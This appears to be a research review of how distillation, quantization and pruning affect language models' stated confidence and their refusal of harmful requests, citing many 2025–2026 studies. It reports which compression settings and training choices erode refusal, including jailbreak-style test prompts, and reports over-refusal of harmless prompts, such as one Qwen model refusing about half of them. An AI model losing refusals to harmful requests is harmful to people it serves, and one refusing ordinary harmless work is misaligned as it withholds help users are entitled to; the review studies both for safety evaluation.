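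### Token probabilities and confidence in words

Confidence can mean the probability a model assigns to the tokens of its answer, or a statement such as "Confidence: 85%" that it writes after answering. Users read the written statement, which is available even from closed models. But a model generates that number like any other text, so it can learn to write "95%" just because high numbers were common in its training data.

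A model's stated confidence can differ a lot from the confidence measured from its internal activations. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes reasoning models that stated too much confidence on factual questions, even though a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations) gave calibrated estimates for the same answers. The models had usable information about their own accuracy that their stated confidence didn't reflect. The paper also cites work by Kumaran in which stated confidence was a far better predictor of whether a model would submit an answer or abstain than of whether the answer would be right.

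*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared how decisively models worded their reasoning with several estimates of their internal confidence. The correlation was 0.63 for an estimate based on token probabilities, but only 0.10 for one based on how consistently the model repeated a step when the researchers resampled it. A finding about one kind of confidence may therefore not hold for another.

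### An overconfident teacher

A student can become overconfident by copying an overconfident teacher. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, measured this with token probabilities on algebra problems with five answer choices. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the student was an 86-million-parameter classifier. They also trained a probe on the teacher's activations to predict the right choice, then trained a second student on the probe's probabilities instead of the teacher's.

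| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% | 30 points |
| Student of the teacher | 48% | 26.6% | 21 points |
| Probe | 52% | 50.3% | 2 points |
| Student of the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% | 6 points |

Brown and Russell conclude that ordinary distillation transfers the teacher's miscalibration. The student's gap between confidence and accuracy is smaller than its teacher's, so distillation didn't make overconfidence worse by this measure. The gap is still large for a model whose accuracy is only slightly above the 20% expected from guessing.

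They give no confidence figure for the same classifier trained without a teacher, which might also have been overconfident. The comparison between the two students is better evidence that the teacher matters, because the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 21 points to 6 when the source of the probabilities changed. But the probe learned from the correct answers, so this method needs labeled questions. Both students are far weaker than a usable agent model, and the calibration result comes from a single data set.

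### A student weaker than its teacher

A student could become overconfident by copying even a well-calibrated teacher. Suppose the teacher is right 90% of the time and its confidence is 90%. A student that copies this confidence but is right only 60% of the time is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

Whether a student's confidence still matches its accuracy depends on its training targets. Busbridge and colleagues tested this on 198-million-parameter students trained to predict ordinary web text. The teachers were almost perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.4% and 0.6%. Students that learned from the teacher's full probability distribution were also well calibrated, despite being weaker, while students that learned only from the teacher's top choice for each token were overconfident. Increasing training from about 4 billion tokens to 128 billion improved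 calibration for the full-distribution students and worsened it for the top-choice students.

The loss explains both results. A student minimizes it by matching the teacher's average probabilities across contexts the student can't tell apart. Suppose the teacher is 95% sure of "A" in half of a group of similar contexts and 95% sure of "B" in the other half. A student too small to distinguish the halves minimizes the loss by giving each token 50%, so its confidence falls along with its ability.

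Suppose instead that the teacher is uncertain and gives "A" a probability of 60% in every context. A student trained on the full distribution also ends up at 60%. A student trained on the top choice gets "A" as its target every time, so it moves toward 100% confidence in a token that is right 60% of the time. This fits the finding that overconfidence from top-choice training shrank as the teacher grew, since a larger teacher is less uncertain and training on its top choice discards less of that uncertainty.

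Students of large teachers were also less confident than their teachers on many uncertain predictions. Busbridge and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the students had trouble learning unlikely outcomes. However, a well-calibrated student should be less confident than its teacher if it is less accurate.

So a student doesn't become overconfident just because it is weak, at least when confidence is measured by token probabilities and training data is plentiful. The risk is greater when the student learns to state its confidence from teacher-written answers, because "Confidence: 95%" appears there only after the teacher's good reasoning. The student gets no examples of what confidence to state after its own bad reasoning. Keeping only correct answers, as DeepSeek did for its students' reasoning problems, removes most examples of suitable confidence after bad reasoning, even when the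 teacher produced some.

Other results suggest that a weaker student can lose some calibration, though not much. In Brown and Russell's experiment, a probe with a gap of 2 points produced a student with a gap of 6. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) reports on distilling large models for tabular data into small ones across 153 data sets. The ECE of decision-tree students was within about 0.01 of the teacher's, and that of small neural networks was 0.02 to 0.04 worse. Each configuration ran only once, but the average over so many data sets should be fairly stable.

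### A teacher that has seen the answer

In some recent methods, the teacher gets information that the student won't have once deployed, such as a worked solution or a test result. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, treats such information as safe if the student could reconstruct it from what it observes when deployed, and harmful if the student would have to presuppose or memorize it. The correct answer is an obvious example of harmful information.

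In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that on-policy self-distillation makes students overconfident. In this method, one model acts as both student and teacher. The student receives a question $x$, writes an answer and then states its confidence. The teacher receives the question and helpful context $z$, and scores the student's text, including the stated confidence. A teacher that can see the solution favors numbers close to 100%, so the student learns to state them too, though it never sees the solution.

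The formal argument compares the student's chance of answering $x$ correctly, $\mu(x)$, with the teacher's chance when it also sees the extra context $z$, $\mu_T(x, z)$. If $z$ carries any information about success that $x$ doesn't, no function of $x$ alone can equal $\mu_T$. The student, however large, therefore can't reproduce the teacher's confidence exactly.

This doesn't yet imply overconfidence. Imagine that the student gets 60% of some kind of question right, and that $z$ merely reveals whether each answer was right. The teacher would be 100% confident in six answers out of ten and 0% confident in the other four. The average is 60%, so a student that learned the average would be perfectly calibrated. The bias comes from a further step in the argument. Developers choose contexts that help, so the teacher succeeds more often than the student does:

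$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mu_T(X,Z) - \mu(X)\right] > 0$$

If $z$ is always a correct solution, the teacher's confidence is near 100% on every question, and so is the average confidence that the student learns. The problem is that $z$ always helps the teacher. Extra information would not distort average confidence if it were as likely to reveal failure as success.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether confidence still matches accuracy after distillation, using Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct with two self-distillation methods, SDFT and SDPO. The tasks were science questions and tool use. The paper's figures don't support its claim that distillation widens the overconfidence gap.

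| Model and task | Accuracy: before, SDFT, SDPO | Mean confidence: before, SDFT, SDPO | Overconfidence gap in points: before, SDFT, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 31.0%, 49.1%, 80.6% | 89.7%, 97.2%, 93.5% | 58.7, 48.1, 12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 64.7%, 67.6%, 66.2% | 97.1%, 99.6%, 97.3% | 32.4, 32.0, 31.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 33.8%, 45.2%, 63.0% | 83.1%, 88.2%, 94.9% | 49.3, 43.0, 31.9 |
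| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 54.4%, 67.6%, 68.0% | 91.1%, 98.1%, 98.5% | 36.7, 30.5, 30.5 |

Mean confidence rose in all eight comparisons, as the argument predicts. But accuracy rose more, so the gap between them shrank in all eight, though barely for Qwen3-8B on tool use. Because confidence was already close to its maximum, the gap nearly equals the error rate. Distillation therefore failed to correct overconfidence the models already had, but it did not cause preferential degradation of calibration relative to the model before distillation.

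Zhang and colleagues also trained both models with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses no teacher, and the results support the same conclusion. SDPO had a lower ECE than GRPO in three of the four cases, by between 0.006 and 0.067, and a higher one in the fourth. If a teacher with access to the answer were the main cause of overconfidence, GRPO should have had a clearly lower ECE.

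The most worrying result is a loss of discrimination after SDFT. Zhang and colleagues measure discrimination with strict pairwise ranking (SPR), the chance that a right answer has strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. Unlike AUROC, SPR gives no credit for ties, so a model with the same confidence in every answer scores zero. SDFT lowered Qwen3-8B's SPR on tool use from 0.396 to 0.085. Even if all the remaining pairs were ties, AUROC could be no higher than 0.54, so the model's confidence had become almost useless for finding failed tool calls. Accuracy on the same task rose by 3 points, which makes this preferential degradation. The loss hardly shows in the overconfidence gap, which went from 32.4 to 32.0.

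But SPR rose in six of the eight comparisons, including all four with SDPO. The other drop was from 0.488 to 0.397, for Olmo on science questions with SDFT.

#### Replacing the teacher's confidence

The proposed repair, CaOPD, keeps the teacher's guidance on the answer and discards its confidence. For each training question, the student writes several answers without help, and an automatic checker grades them. The share that is right,

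$$\hat\mu(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(x, a_k)$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer $a_k$ and 0 otherwise, replaces the stated confidence in the text that both models score. It also replaces the confidence in the teacher's extra context. If the student gets five out of eight attempts right, it learns to write about 63% after answering that question. Eight attempts per question were enough, and the finished model needs no extra sampling in use.

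Adding the repair to SDFT lowered Qwen3-8B's gap on tool use from 32.0 points to −0.7 and raised SPR from 0.085 to 0.555. Accuracy rose slightly, from 67.6% to 70.6%. ECE fell less than the gap did, from 0.321 to 0.228. An ECE of 0.228 with a gap near zero means the model was still badly overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others, and these errors canceled in the average.

The repair also overcorrected or undercorrected in other cases. Qwen3-8B became underconfident by 11.8 points on science questions with SDFT, and Olmo remained overconfident by 22.7 points with SDPO. Still, ECE and SPR improved in every case that Zhang and colleagues report, and accuracy never fell by more than half a point. On science questions with Qwen3-8B, RLCR, a reinforcement learning method that rewards calibration directly, had almost the same ECE as the repair (0.143 versus 0.141) but much lower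 accuracy (65.8% versus 80.3%).

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* uses a probe to make a similar substitution. The model writes reasoning traces, the probe scores them, and the probe's score replaces the stated confidence before fine-tuning. In both methods, the student learns to state a confidence derived from evidence about the model's own answers.

All of these experiments use self-distillation at one model size. Zhang and colleagues repeated theirs on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and mean confidence after SDFT stayed near 100% throughout. But each model was its own teacher, so the results don't show what happens when a large model teaches a small one. In ordinary on-policy distillation, the kind used to produce Qwen3-8B, a larger teacher is given the same text as the student. The teacher is more capable but has no extra information, so the argument about hidden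 information doesn't apply.

### Comparing large teachers with small students

Direct measurements on language models of realistic size are scarce. Gani and colleagues came closest when they compared DeepSeek's R1 (671 billion parameters) with a later 8-billion-parameter student that learned from R1's reasoning. On two sets of very hard questions, the student worded its reasoning more decisively than R1 and assigned higher probabilities to its tokens, but answered fewer questions correctly. On one set, Humanity's Last Exam, the student answered only 6.3% of questions correctly, yet its reasoning averaged 0.68 on a decisiveness scale from 0 to 1.

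This is the pattern one would expect if calibration got worse from large to small, but the study doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense. Its main score for a reasoning step is

$$F = 1 - |D - C|$$

where $D$ is how decisive the wording is, as rated by another language model, and $C$ is an estimate of internal confidence. A model that is sure of itself, sounds sure and is wrong gets a high score. By this measure the student did slightly better than R1 on one set and about the same on the other. The researchers also ran R1 in quantized form, so the comparison mixes the effects of distillation, size and quantization.

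Gani and colleagues then compared the R1 student with Qwen3-8B, which shares its base model. The R1 student's wording was more decisive, but its token probabilities showed less confidence. Qwen3-8B is also a distilled model, although they treat it as the version without distillation, so the comparison is between students of two different teachers.

Gani and colleagues found the opposite for wording when they compared two assistants, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with versions fine-tuned on reasoning written by R1. On graduate-level science questions, decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 in the Llama model and from 0.96 to 0.58 in the Qwen model. Internal confidence, estimated from token probabilities, rose slightly in the Llama model and fell by less than 0.1 in the Qwen model. The students had picked up R1's habit of hesitating and correcting itself, which shows that a small model can learn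 to sound careful without becoming less sure. The study doesn't report accuracy for these models, so it can't show whether the extra hesitation was justified.

Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, gives an example of a well-calibrated large teacher and a poorly calibrated small student, and concludes that distillation doesn't necessarily transfer calibration. There is even less evidence for agents. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) calls the transfer of calibration to smaller agents largely untested.

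### Recalibrating the student or its teacher

The easiest remedy is to correct the student's confidence after training. Temperature scaling leaves the weights unchanged and divides the model's logits by a single number, the temperature, chosen to best fit held-out questions with known answers. At a temperature of 2, a confidence of 95% in a yes-or-no answer becomes 81%. In *Pocket Foundation Models*, temperature scaling recovered most of the calibration that the small neural networks had lost, using 5% of the data.

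Temperature scaling never changes which answer a model prefers, so it doesn't affect accuracy. For yes-or-no answers, it also preserves their ranking by confidence, so it can't improve discrimination between right and wrong answers. Rescaling could lower Qwen3-8B's confidence on tool use from 99.6% to match its 67.6% accuracy, but it couldn't identify which answers were wrong. A single temperature fitted to ordinary questions may also leave the model overconfident on rare ones.

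Correcting the teacher's confidence before distillation can help more. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled image classifiers from 17 teachers. A teacher's calibration error explained 90–92% of the variation in student accuracy, compared with 56–68% for the teacher's own accuracy. They then applied a temperature of 1.5 to the teacher alone and measured the overconfident part of ECE, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. In one teacher-student pair, it fell from 11.2 to 2.4 points for the teacher and from 11.1 to 2.9 for the student. In another, it fell from 9.3 to 1.2 for the teacher and from 16.9 to 8.5 for the student. Student accuracy rose by between half a point and one point in both pairs.

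In the second pair, the student's calibration was about 7 points worse than its teacher's both before and after the correction. Calibrating the teacher seems to have removed the overconfidence the student inherited, but not the part that came from the student itself or from its training on true labels. This remaining part isn't inevitable, since the first pair had almost none of it. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (Medina, Honeine and colleagues, 2026), which also studied image classifiers, likewise found that calibration passes from teacher to student independently of accuracy.

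A uniform correction lowers the teacher's confidence on easy and hard cases alike. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, instead targeted the hard cases, using small text classifiers. They first fine-tuned the teacher to spread its probability more widely on examples that it got wrong or was unsure about. Then, wherever its top choice was still wrong, they moved some probability from that choice to the right one. The amount moved was

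$$\delta = \min\bigl(0.5\,p_{\text{wrong}},\; 0.7\,(p_{\text{wrong}} - p_{\text{right}})\bigr)$$

If the teacher gives a wrong answer 60% and the right one 30%, $\delta$ is 21 points, and the student learns from 39% for the wrong answer and 51% for the right one. The other probabilities don't change, so the student can still learn from them which answers resemble each other.

When models sorted bank customers' messages into 77 categories, the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.83 with ordinary distillation to 0.92 with this method. Students trained this way also had an average confidence of about 28% in their wrong answers, compared with 75–86% for three other distillation methods. The advantage disappeared on news articles with only four categories, where their average confidence in wrong answers was 80% and one of the other methods did equally well. The researchers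 expect even less benefit when there are only two options, because the teacher then has no pattern of plausible alternatives to pass on. That would include an agent's choice between asking a person and going ahead.

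## Refusal after quantization and pruning

Compression offers the cleanest test of preferential degradation because researchers can give a model the same harmful requests before and after compressing it, with no new training in between. If the two tests are otherwise identical, any change in refusal is probably due to compression.

### Large losses that quality scores missed

The most alarming results come from *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), which tested six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters in 51 combinations of model and format. Most of the compressed copies, or builds, used GGUF formats, which are common in software that runs models on laptops. The number in a GGUF format's name is roughly how many bits it uses per weight, so Q5_K_M uses about 5. Eleven others were 4-bit builds made with AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that use sample text to decide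 how to round the weights.

Kadadekar classed a build as a "hidden danger" if its quality stayed within 2 points of the baseline (or improved) while refusal fell by at least 10 points. The baseline was the same model at 16 bits or, where that was unavailable, at the highest precision tested. Nine builds met this definition, including seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds. The quality measure in the table is BERTScore, which rates how close in meaning a model's text is to a reference answer.

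| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

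A tenth build, Mistral 7B at Q2_K, narrowly failed to meet the definition because its quality fell by 2.1 points. The four AWQ and GPTQ builds that aren't in the table were all Qwen models. The two smaller ones lost quality along with refusal, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

In contrast, no GGUF build at 5 to 8 bits or in the 4-bit format Q4_K_M changed refusal by more than 2.7 points, according to the language model that judged the answers. Using 4 bits therefore can't by itself explain the losses under AWQ and GPTQ. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds after checking it on all the safety tests.

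Kadadekar also checked whether any quality score could replace a safety test. Each of the 36 pairs of quality and safety measures correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. With so few builds per model, these correlations are noisy, and unrelated measures would produce much the same pattern. Whether the sign differences are real or noise, a developer can't use the quality scores to decide whether to test refusal.

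A screening score that combines four features of how refusals are worded did better. Builds that refused less also tended to open their remaining refusals in more varied ways. The score flagged all ten builds that met or narrowly missed the definition and cleared about half of the 45 compressed builds. However, Kadadekar chose the score's features and cutoff using the same builds. Computing the score also requires a model's answers to harmful prompts, and a developer who has those can count the refusals directly.

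### How far to trust the largest losses

The study has one author and covers only single-turn prompts in English. Language models judged the answers, and no human checked their judgments. A second judge model agreed with the first on 89.9% of answers, and using it changed none of the ten classifications. But the refusal figures in the table don't always match the first judge's. By the first judge's count, no 3-bit build changed refusal by more than 8.2 points, so the 3-bit Llama in the table would not have met the 10-point threshold.

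A more serious problem is that Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in others, and doesn't discuss whether this affected refusal. Programs can format the same chat prompt differently, and a model may refuse less if the prompt lacks the formatting it was trained on. A gain of 8 points in BERTScore is also odd for a model that has only lost precision, so something besides rounding may have changed.

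Other studies of the same models found much smaller losses or none. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026), Llama 3.2 1B lost only 0.4 points of refusal with another 4-bit method, NF4. The closest comparison is *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), which applied AWQ and GPTQ to Llama 3.2 3B and ran the quantized models in the same software as the original. On prompts written to get around refusal, the AWQ model complied about as often as the original (+1.0 points), and the GPTQ model complied 5.2 points less often. Kadadekar found losses of more than 20 points with both methods. The two studies used different prompts and different AWQ and GPTQ software, so the comparison doesn't prove that Kadadekar's result is an artifact, but it does make the 60-point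 losses weak evidence about AWQ and GPTQ in general.

### Smaller changes in both directions

Abbas and colleagues tested eight models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They corrected automatic counts using human labels on a sample of answers, and estimated that 4-bit quantization lowered average refusal from 63.6% to 60.0% and raised average harmful compliance from 28.0% to 30.6%. The effect varied widely between models. By an automatic count, refusal fell significantly in four of the eight, including a drop of 18.5 percentage points in SmolLM2-1.7B, and rose significantly in none.

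It is hard to say whether that loss is preferential degradation. On one test of SmolLM2-1.7B's ability to tell correct answers from made-up ones, accuracy rose by 9.8 points or fell by 13.6, depending on how the researchers presented and scored the options. At 8 bits, the same model's refusal rate was about 10 points higher than the original's.

Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, found that refusal held or rose slightly at 4 bits in four ordinary chat models.

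| Model | Harmful prompts refused: 16-bit, 4-bit | Answers graded harmful: 16-bit, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 38.3%, 40.3% | 20.4%, 18.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 70.6%, 72.8% | 4.8%, 4.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.4%, 78.9% | 6.7%, 5.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.8%, 96.2% | 2.2%, 2.2% |

*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, but its figures don't support it. Its main measure, "safety erosion", is the percentage of 100 harmful prompts that the original model refused but the compressed model didn't. This was between 2% and 10% at 4 bits, and as high as 14% after a fifth of the weights were pruned. The measure leaves out new refusals. At 4 bits, Llama 3.2 1B lost 5 refusals but gained 16, so it refused 11 more prompts than before. Across the six models, the net change in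 refusals ranged from −3 to +11 percentage points at 4 bits and from −5 to +3 after pruning. Li and colleagues detected refusals by keyword, which adds further noise.

More refusal isn't always an improvement. In one of Kaya's tests, 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of prompts written to get around refusal, compared with 45.0% for the original model. But its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the same style rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm. Abbas and colleagues found that refusal of harmless prompts rose by 22.4 points in one small Qwen model at 4 bits and fell by 15.2 in another.

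Developers can also quantize a model's KV cache, the stored intermediate results for text it has already processed. This matters for agents, whose caches grow with every tool result. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), refusal rates stayed within about 2 points of the baseline with an 8-bit or 4-bit cache. At 3 bits, the rate fell by 19 points in one model and rose by 11 and 15 in two others. At 2 bits, it fell in all six models, from 72.8% to 13.4% in the worst case.

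These results don't support a general rule that moderate quantization weakens refusal more than it weakens performance. Some builds lose refusal without a matching drop in quality scores, while others made from the same model don't.

### Where refusal sits in the weights

Such losses may occur because refusal depends on a small part of the network, which compression can damage without affecting much else. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, cite work by Wei and colleagues in which removing as little as 3% of a model's parameters compromised its safety. Those parameters were chosen for their role in safety, so ordinary pruning wouldn't necessarily have the same effect. Researchers also disagree about where the important part is. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) places refusal mainly in the network's middle MLP layers, which process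 each token separately. Another study that Patel and colleagues cite found that safety training mostly changes the late layers.

Kadadekar looked for signs of such damage in the AWQ and GPTQ builds, and defined the "safety-associated" neurons in each layer examined as the 5% whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others. But the ratio was about the same in builds that lost refusal and builds that didn't, so it can't explain why only some lost it.

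Kadadekar also measured the refusal direction, a single direction in a model's internal activations that Arditi and colleagues found largely controls whether the model refuses. Researchers estimate it from the difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In every quantized build, including those that had lost most of their refusals, the cosine similarity between the new direction and the original was above 0.97, so the two were at most about 14 degrees apart.

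Behavior can change even when the direction is stable, because a harmful prompt may no longer push the model as far along it. Kaya measured that push and found that it didn't reliably predict behavior either. In Qwen 2.5 3B, 4-bit quantization weakened the push in a test where the model became more compliant, but weakened it more in a test where compliance didn't change significantly. Prosvirnin and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they measured how well a model's internal state separated dangerous prompts from harmless ones. In Qwen3 1.7B, 4-bit quantization made this separation slightly worse, yet the model refused slightly more.

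#### Testing the rounding error itself

Kaya's main experiment asked whether refusal changes because quantization disturbs the weights at all, or because of the particular errors it introduces. Let $W$ be the original weights and $E$ the rounding error that quantization adds to them. Kaya built full-precision models with weights

$$W + aE$$

where $a = 1$ reproduces the quantized model, $a = 1/2$ halves the error and $a = -1$ reverses it. Other versions replaced $E$ with shuffled or random errors of the same size.

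On prompts written to get around refusal, the real rounding error from quantization lowered Llama 3.2 3B's compliance by about 10 points. The reversed error raised it by 3.7 points, though this change was not significant by itself. Of the six shuffled and random versions, some raised compliance and others lowered it, by as much as 7 points, with an average change of −1.1 points. The effect of quantization therefore depended mostly on the specific pattern of rounding errors, which differs from one build to the next.

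This could explain why studies of the same model disagree. It also shows how a quality check can miss a change in refusal. Half of the real error hardly changed the probabilities the model gave to ordinary text, but it lowered compliance by 5.8 points, so the model refused more. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the real error made the model more likely to continue a harmful reply already started for it. By an automatic count, the rate of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, and Kaya's own labels gave a larger increase with a wide margin of error.

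These experiments covered two models and only a few artificial errors for each. Still, none of the internal measurements or quality scores reliably predicted which builds would change. Kaya concludes that developers should compare each build with its original and use 8 bits when they have enough memory.

### Removing whole layers

Pruning can do much more damage than rounding. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed whole blocks (the repeated layers) from four chat models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They chose the blocks whose output was most similar to their input, assuming these contributed least. They removed 2 of 16 blocks from the Llama and OLMo models, 4 of 24 from SmolLM2 and 7 of 28 from Qwen.

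Pruning cut the models' refusal rate on unsafe prompts from 66–97% to 29–51%. It damaged more basic abilities even more, so it didn't preferentially degrade safety. The pruned models kept at most 5% of their original tool-calling score and at most 7% of their mathematics score. They kept 75–85% of their safety score, which averages refusal of unsafe prompts with compliance on harmless ones. That overstates how much survived, since a model that refuses nothing scores 50%. After correction for this, they kept 29–64%, still far more than for tool calling. Some of the answers that replaced refusals may have been incoherent rather than harmful, because the researchers detected refusals by phrase and didn't check whether the other answers were harmful.

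No developer would release a model in this state, so its behavior after retraining matters more. Dhoka and colleagues retrained each pruned model on answers written by its unpruned version, which is distillation with the original model as teacher. The data covered tool calls, structured output, instructions, mathematics, safety and general requests in equal parts. After a million tokens of retraining, the safety score recovered to at least 96% of its original value in all four models. Tool calling recovered to 54–97% and mathematics to only 15–38%.

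For Qwen, this retraining also restored a fault, the refusal of harmless prompts. The unpruned model refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. The retrained model refused 59% of harmless prompts, and it still refused 52% after 4.48 million tokens of training. The retraining had worked as intended, since the student learned to refuse both unsafe and harmless prompts as its teacher did.

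A different data mixture removed the excessive caution at a high cost. An automated planner that divided the training budget gave none of it to Qwen's safety data. The resulting model refused only 6% of harmless prompts, but it also refused only 50% of unsafe ones. The combined safety score hides this change almost completely:

| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Combined safety score |
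|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 51% | 73% |
| Pruned, then retrained without safety data | 50% | 6% | 72% |

The retrained model kept 99% of the original's safety by the combined score but lost almost half of the original's refusals of unsafe requests. Similarly, a model that asks for approval less often overall might fail to ask in many cases where approval is needed while its combined score improves or stays flat, so under-asking and over-asking need separate scores.

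### Including safety in the compression objective

Standard quantization methods are designed to keep a model's outputs close to the original's on a small sample of ordinary text, which may contain few situations that call for refusal. Developers can instead change what the method is designed to preserve.

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, use the base model, from before chat and safety training, as an example of what to avoid. Their method adjusts the weights before rounding so as to minimize

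$$L = \text{KL}(p^{\text{tuned}} \,\|\, p^{Q}) - \alpha\,\text{KL}(p^{\text{base}} \,\|\, p^{Q})$$

where $p^{\text{tuned}}$, $p^{\text{base}}$ and $p^{Q}$ are the token probabilities of the finished chat model, the base model and the quantized model. The first term pulls the quantized model toward the chat model on the 500 tokens the chat model finds most likely. The second pushes it away from the base model on the 500 tokens where the two reference models differ most. The method needs no harmful prompts, because it assumes that these differences capture the effect of safety training.

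The researchers quantized both the weights and the activations to 4 bits, which is harsher than quantizing the weights alone. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.6 on SafetyBench at full precision, 57.5 with the best standard method and 60.1 with the new method. Its average score on 11 ordinary tasks was about the same with both methods. On Qwen2 7B, the new method scored only 0.3 points higher on SafetyBench than the best standard method.

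These gains are less certain than they look. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.75, which gave the best SafetyBench score of the five values they tried for Llama. At 0.5 the score was 58.1, barely above the standard method's. SafetyBench is also multiple-choice, so it mostly tests whether a model can identify safe behavior. A model that can do this may still comply with a harmful request. The researchers also report that Qwen2 7B resisted harmful prompts better.

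*Q-realign* (2026) uses harmful prompts directly. It keeps each layer's activations on harmless inputs close to the original model's and pushes activations on harmful inputs away from the harmless region, so that the model can tell the two kinds of input apart more easily. The method aims to repair safety during quantization, including safety lost before compression.

Pruning can protect refusal in a similar way. Patel and colleagues propose a method that prunes a model differently for each input. If the model's internal activity looks more like its usual response to harmful prompts than to harmless ones, the method keeps the channels most active on harmful prompts. With 30% of channels pruned, one model refused 57% of a set of adversarial prompts, compared with 38% under the same kind of pruning without this protection. The paper's text and tables disagree on some related figures, so the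 size of the improvement is uncertain. The protection may also fail when a risky action looks routine, because it depends on the model's activity resembling its response to harmful prompts.

Pruning can increase refusal if it targets the weights that produce harmful text. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), this kind of pruning raised refusal on one benchmark from 55.7% to 93.2%. According to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), removing such weights increased refusal in models with safety training but decreased it in models without any. This suggests the pruning made existing refusal behavior easier to trigger but couldn't create it where there was none.

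Developers can also prepare a model for compression in advance. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) fine-tune a model to refuse while gradually removing the neurons that matter most for safety. The remaining neurons have to take over, so refusal depends less on any small group of them. Across four models, this made refusal much more robust to pruning meant to destroy it and largely preserved general capabilities.

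## Refusal after distillation

Distillation is meant to change a finished model, whereas compression is meant to change it as little as possible. During distillation, refusal can disappear in two ways that are easy to confuse.

A student model can end up without the teacher's refusals in two ways. A student that starts as a base model has no safety training of its own, so if the developer collects only the teacher's answers to harmless questions, nothing in the data shows it when to decline. A student that starts as a finished assistant already refuses harmful requests, but the new training can overwrite that behavior.

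Developers can detect missing refusals by comparing the student with its teacher, and the student needs some kind of safety training to learn them. Detecting overwriting requires comparing the student with the model it was before distillation. Developers may be able to prevent overwriting by changing how the student trains on the same harmless data.

### How harmless data overwrites refusal

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested overwriting directly in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They distilled three chat models into smaller chat models from the same families: Llama from 8 to 3 billion parameters, Gemma from 9 to 2 billion and Qwen from 7 to 3 billion. The students trained for eight passes on about 11,400 harmless instructions. Half of the training loss came from ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers and half from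 matching the teacher's token probabilities.

The researchers trained two versions of each student, one in the model's chat format and one in plain text. The chat format uses special markers to separate the user's turn from the assistant's, and the plain text omits them. They then tested every student in the chat format on four sets of harmful prompts. As a control, they fine-tuned the same students on the same data without a teacher. The table shows how often the students complied with prompts from two of the sets.

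| Student and test | Before training | Fine-tuned without a teacher, chat format | Distilled, chat format | Distilled, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
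| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

Distillation in the chat format made all three students more compliant with harmful requests. Compliance rose by 1.5 to 8.3 points on AdvBench and JailbreakBench. Refusal weakened even though the students' score for following ordinary instructions rose from 20–22 before distillation to 29–30 after it.

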